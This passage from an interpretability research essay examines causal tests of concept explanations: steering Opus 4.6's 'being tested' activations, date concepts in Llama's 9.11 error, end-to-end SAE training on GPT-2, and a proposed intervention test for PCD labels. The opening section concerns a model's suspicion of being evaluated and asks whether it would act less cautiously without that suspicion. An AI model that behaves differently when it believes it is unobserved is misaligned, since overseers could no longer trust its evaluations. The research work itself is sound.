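Researchers can also intervene on the model and check whether the explanation changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Opus 4.6's suspicion that it is being tested. They took the activations on a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and subtracted those on a matched control prompt. They then added or subtracted this difference at every layer while the model worked through six evaluations. In all six, adding it raised the share of transcripts in which the NLA's explanations referred to a test, and subtracting it lowered that share. This held even for evaluations in which Opus never wrote about being tested.

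The experiment shows that the verbalizer responds as expected to a change in the activation. Like the injected-concept test for PCDs, it is a test of reading, because the researchers had added the vector to the activations that the verbalizer received. It doesn't establish that Opus had such a suspicion before they added it. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

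There is some evidence that the same vectors affect behaviour. On three alignment evaluations in which Opus did voice suspicion that it was being tested, stronger pushes away from the test prompt steadily reduced that suspicion both in what Opus wrote and in the explanations. A fuller test would measure whether Opus also acts differently, such as less cautiously, when it no longer suspects a test.

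### Dates and decimals

For PCDs, the evidence closest to a causal test concerns a well-known mistake by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Huang and colleagues gave the model a set of such comparisons and asked the PCD's decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering. Its answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues (2024), including several of the same researchers, had already found neurons related to dates that contribute to the error. When they suppressed these neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

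The link between dates and this mistake therefore has causal support, unlike the link between liability and refusals, and a PCD concept with a date label was active in the right place. But Meng's intervention acted on neurons that another method had found, and did not change the activation along the PCD's own direction. That direction may respond to anything that looks like a date, including "9.11" in a sum that Llama gets right. If so, the concept would be good at detecting date-like text but might have little to do with the neurons that cause the error.

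Llama's error may also have more than one cause. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies the same error in the same model and hypothesises that it depends on the prompt's format, using versions of the question with and without "Q:" in front. Both versions contain the same numbers, so a concept that responded only to the digits couldn't explain a difference in Llama's answers. Researchers could check whether the PCD's date concepts are more active in the format that produces the error.

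Even a perfect result here would cover only one topic in a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, and the researchers knew in advance what to look for on that topic. An auditor could not use the result to decide whether to trust "Luis" or any other label for which no earlier experiment exists.

### Dictionaries trained on the model's outputs

Another approach builds the causal requirement into training. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) object that an ordinary SAE may learn more about the structure of its data than about the network's computation. They therefore use the KL objective that Huang and colleagues later tried for SAEs. Under this objective, the model runs on the dictionary's output and has to make the same predictions as before, so the dictionary has to preserve whatever information the later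 layers use to make them.

They compared three kinds of dictionary on one layer of GPT-2, choosing versions that damaged its predictions by similar amounts.

| Training objective | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the predictions and the activations of later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

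An ordinary SAE needs more than twice as many active entries to have the same effect on the output, which suggests that many of them encode information that GPT-2 hardly uses at that point.

When the dictionary was trained only to match the model's predictions, the predictions were similar but the model's later activations differed much more from the original ones. The dictionary may therefore work by sending information through the later layers along a different route. Two training runs with different random seeds also learned quite different entries. If many dictionaries produce the right output, producing it doesn't show that any of them contains the model's own variables. The third objective in the table largely fixed these problems. Later activations stayed close to the original ones, different seeds gave similar entries, and automatic interpretability scores were at least as good as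 for ordinary SAEs.

A PCD is even less constrained than the dictionaries that match only predictions, because its messages go to a separate decoder that adapts to them and its objective does not compare the subject model's later activations.

Later research has reduced the compute this approach needs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs to rebuild activations and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap in the model's loss and mostly matched full end-to-end training. A tiny correction to the finished SAE gave over half of the benefit, so much of the original error seems to have had one simple source. Results on other tests were mixed. Some SAEs became better at changing one fact about a city without changing others, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. *Low-Rank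 Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to fit a finished SAE, so the researcher explains a slightly different model.

### A test for PCD concepts

Researchers can't insert a PCD's message into Llama as they would an SAE's output. The columns of W₂ produce vectors for the decoder's first layer, and training has adapted them to that decoder. The rows of W₁ do lie in the space of Llama's layer 15, so an intervention can use those. If *wᵢ* is the row for concept *i*, then

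a′ = a + c · wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖²

is the smallest change to the activation that raises the concept's score by *c*. It leaves everything else in the activation alone, and setting *c* to zero gives back the original exactly.

The test of the "Luis" concept uses two conversations that contain the same question about hormonal imbalances. The system message in the base conversation mentions male-pattern genetic predispositions, while the one in the source conversation points to a woman. At each token of the question, the experimenters set the base conversation's "Luis" score to its value in the source. Llama then finishes its reply and writes a short note about the user in the third person. The outcome is the log-odds of "he" over "she" in that note. In a study of SAE features, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) likewise scores interventions by the language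 model's behaviour and not by the probe that the explanations describe. For a PCD, this means measuring what Llama writes, because the decoder's answers would only show how the decoder interprets the concept.

The experimenters first need to swap the whole layer-15 activation over the question's tokens. Even this might change nothing, because Llama can still attend to the system message, and the test would then be uninformative about the PCD. Suppose the swap moves the log-odds from 2.0 to −1.0, a change of 3.0. If swapping "Luis" alone moves them to 1.7, that concept accounts for 0.3 of the change, or 10%. If changing the scores of all the active concepts moves them to 0.5, the concepts together account for half.

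| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A random direction, with a push of the same length | Any disturbance of that size having the same effect |
| The row of another active concept, with a push of the same length | Any learned concept having the same effect |
| Several sizes of push, including scores that occur naturally | An effect that appears only in states Llama never reaches |
| Arithmetic and other unrelated questions | General damage to the model |
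| Conversations that involve Luis or Jeff but give no clue to the user's gender | A concept for names that has nothing to do with the user |

A change on unrelated questions would make the concept less specific, but it would not cancel an effect on the pronouns.

A null result would be ambiguous, because a direction that detects something well may be poor for changing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features which respond reliably to a concept are often relatively ineffective at steering the model towards it, and that a separate score, based on a feature's effect on the output, identifies the features that are useful for steering. A row can also combine variables. In the two-variable example, the row for "A without B" is roughly A minus B, so pushing along it strengthens A and weakens B. This would also change behaviour that depends on B, which a reader of the label "A"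 would not expect.

Researchers could address the weak writing directions by learning a third matrix that maps the 16 concepts back to layer 15, with the encoder frozen. *ScopeSAE* (2026) similarly trains only a dictionary's decoder on a smaller Llama model, with a loss that combines reconstruction and KL divergence. Adding Braun and colleagues' later-layer term would discourage the new columns from affecting the output through pathways that the original model doesn't use. Any effect found this way would still need confirmation with natural activations. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a learned edit module to find promising tokens, then tests them by patching activations from a real alternative prompt into the unmodified model. In its examples, the output moves towards the alternative.

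To test the code and not just "Luis", the experimenters would repeat the test on perhaps 200 randomly chosen concepts, including rare ones. For each concept, a judge would see Llama's replies before and after the edit, along with the concept's label and the label of another active concept, and pick the label that better explains the change. Guessing would give between 43% and 57% correct in most experiments of this size. The experimenters could test the PCD's decoder in a similar way. They would give it the message with the concept's score changed, ask it what Llama will do, and check its answers against the edited Llama. If the decoder predicted the changes but the judge could not pick the right labels, the concepts would track things that Llama uses, but their labels would not describe those things.
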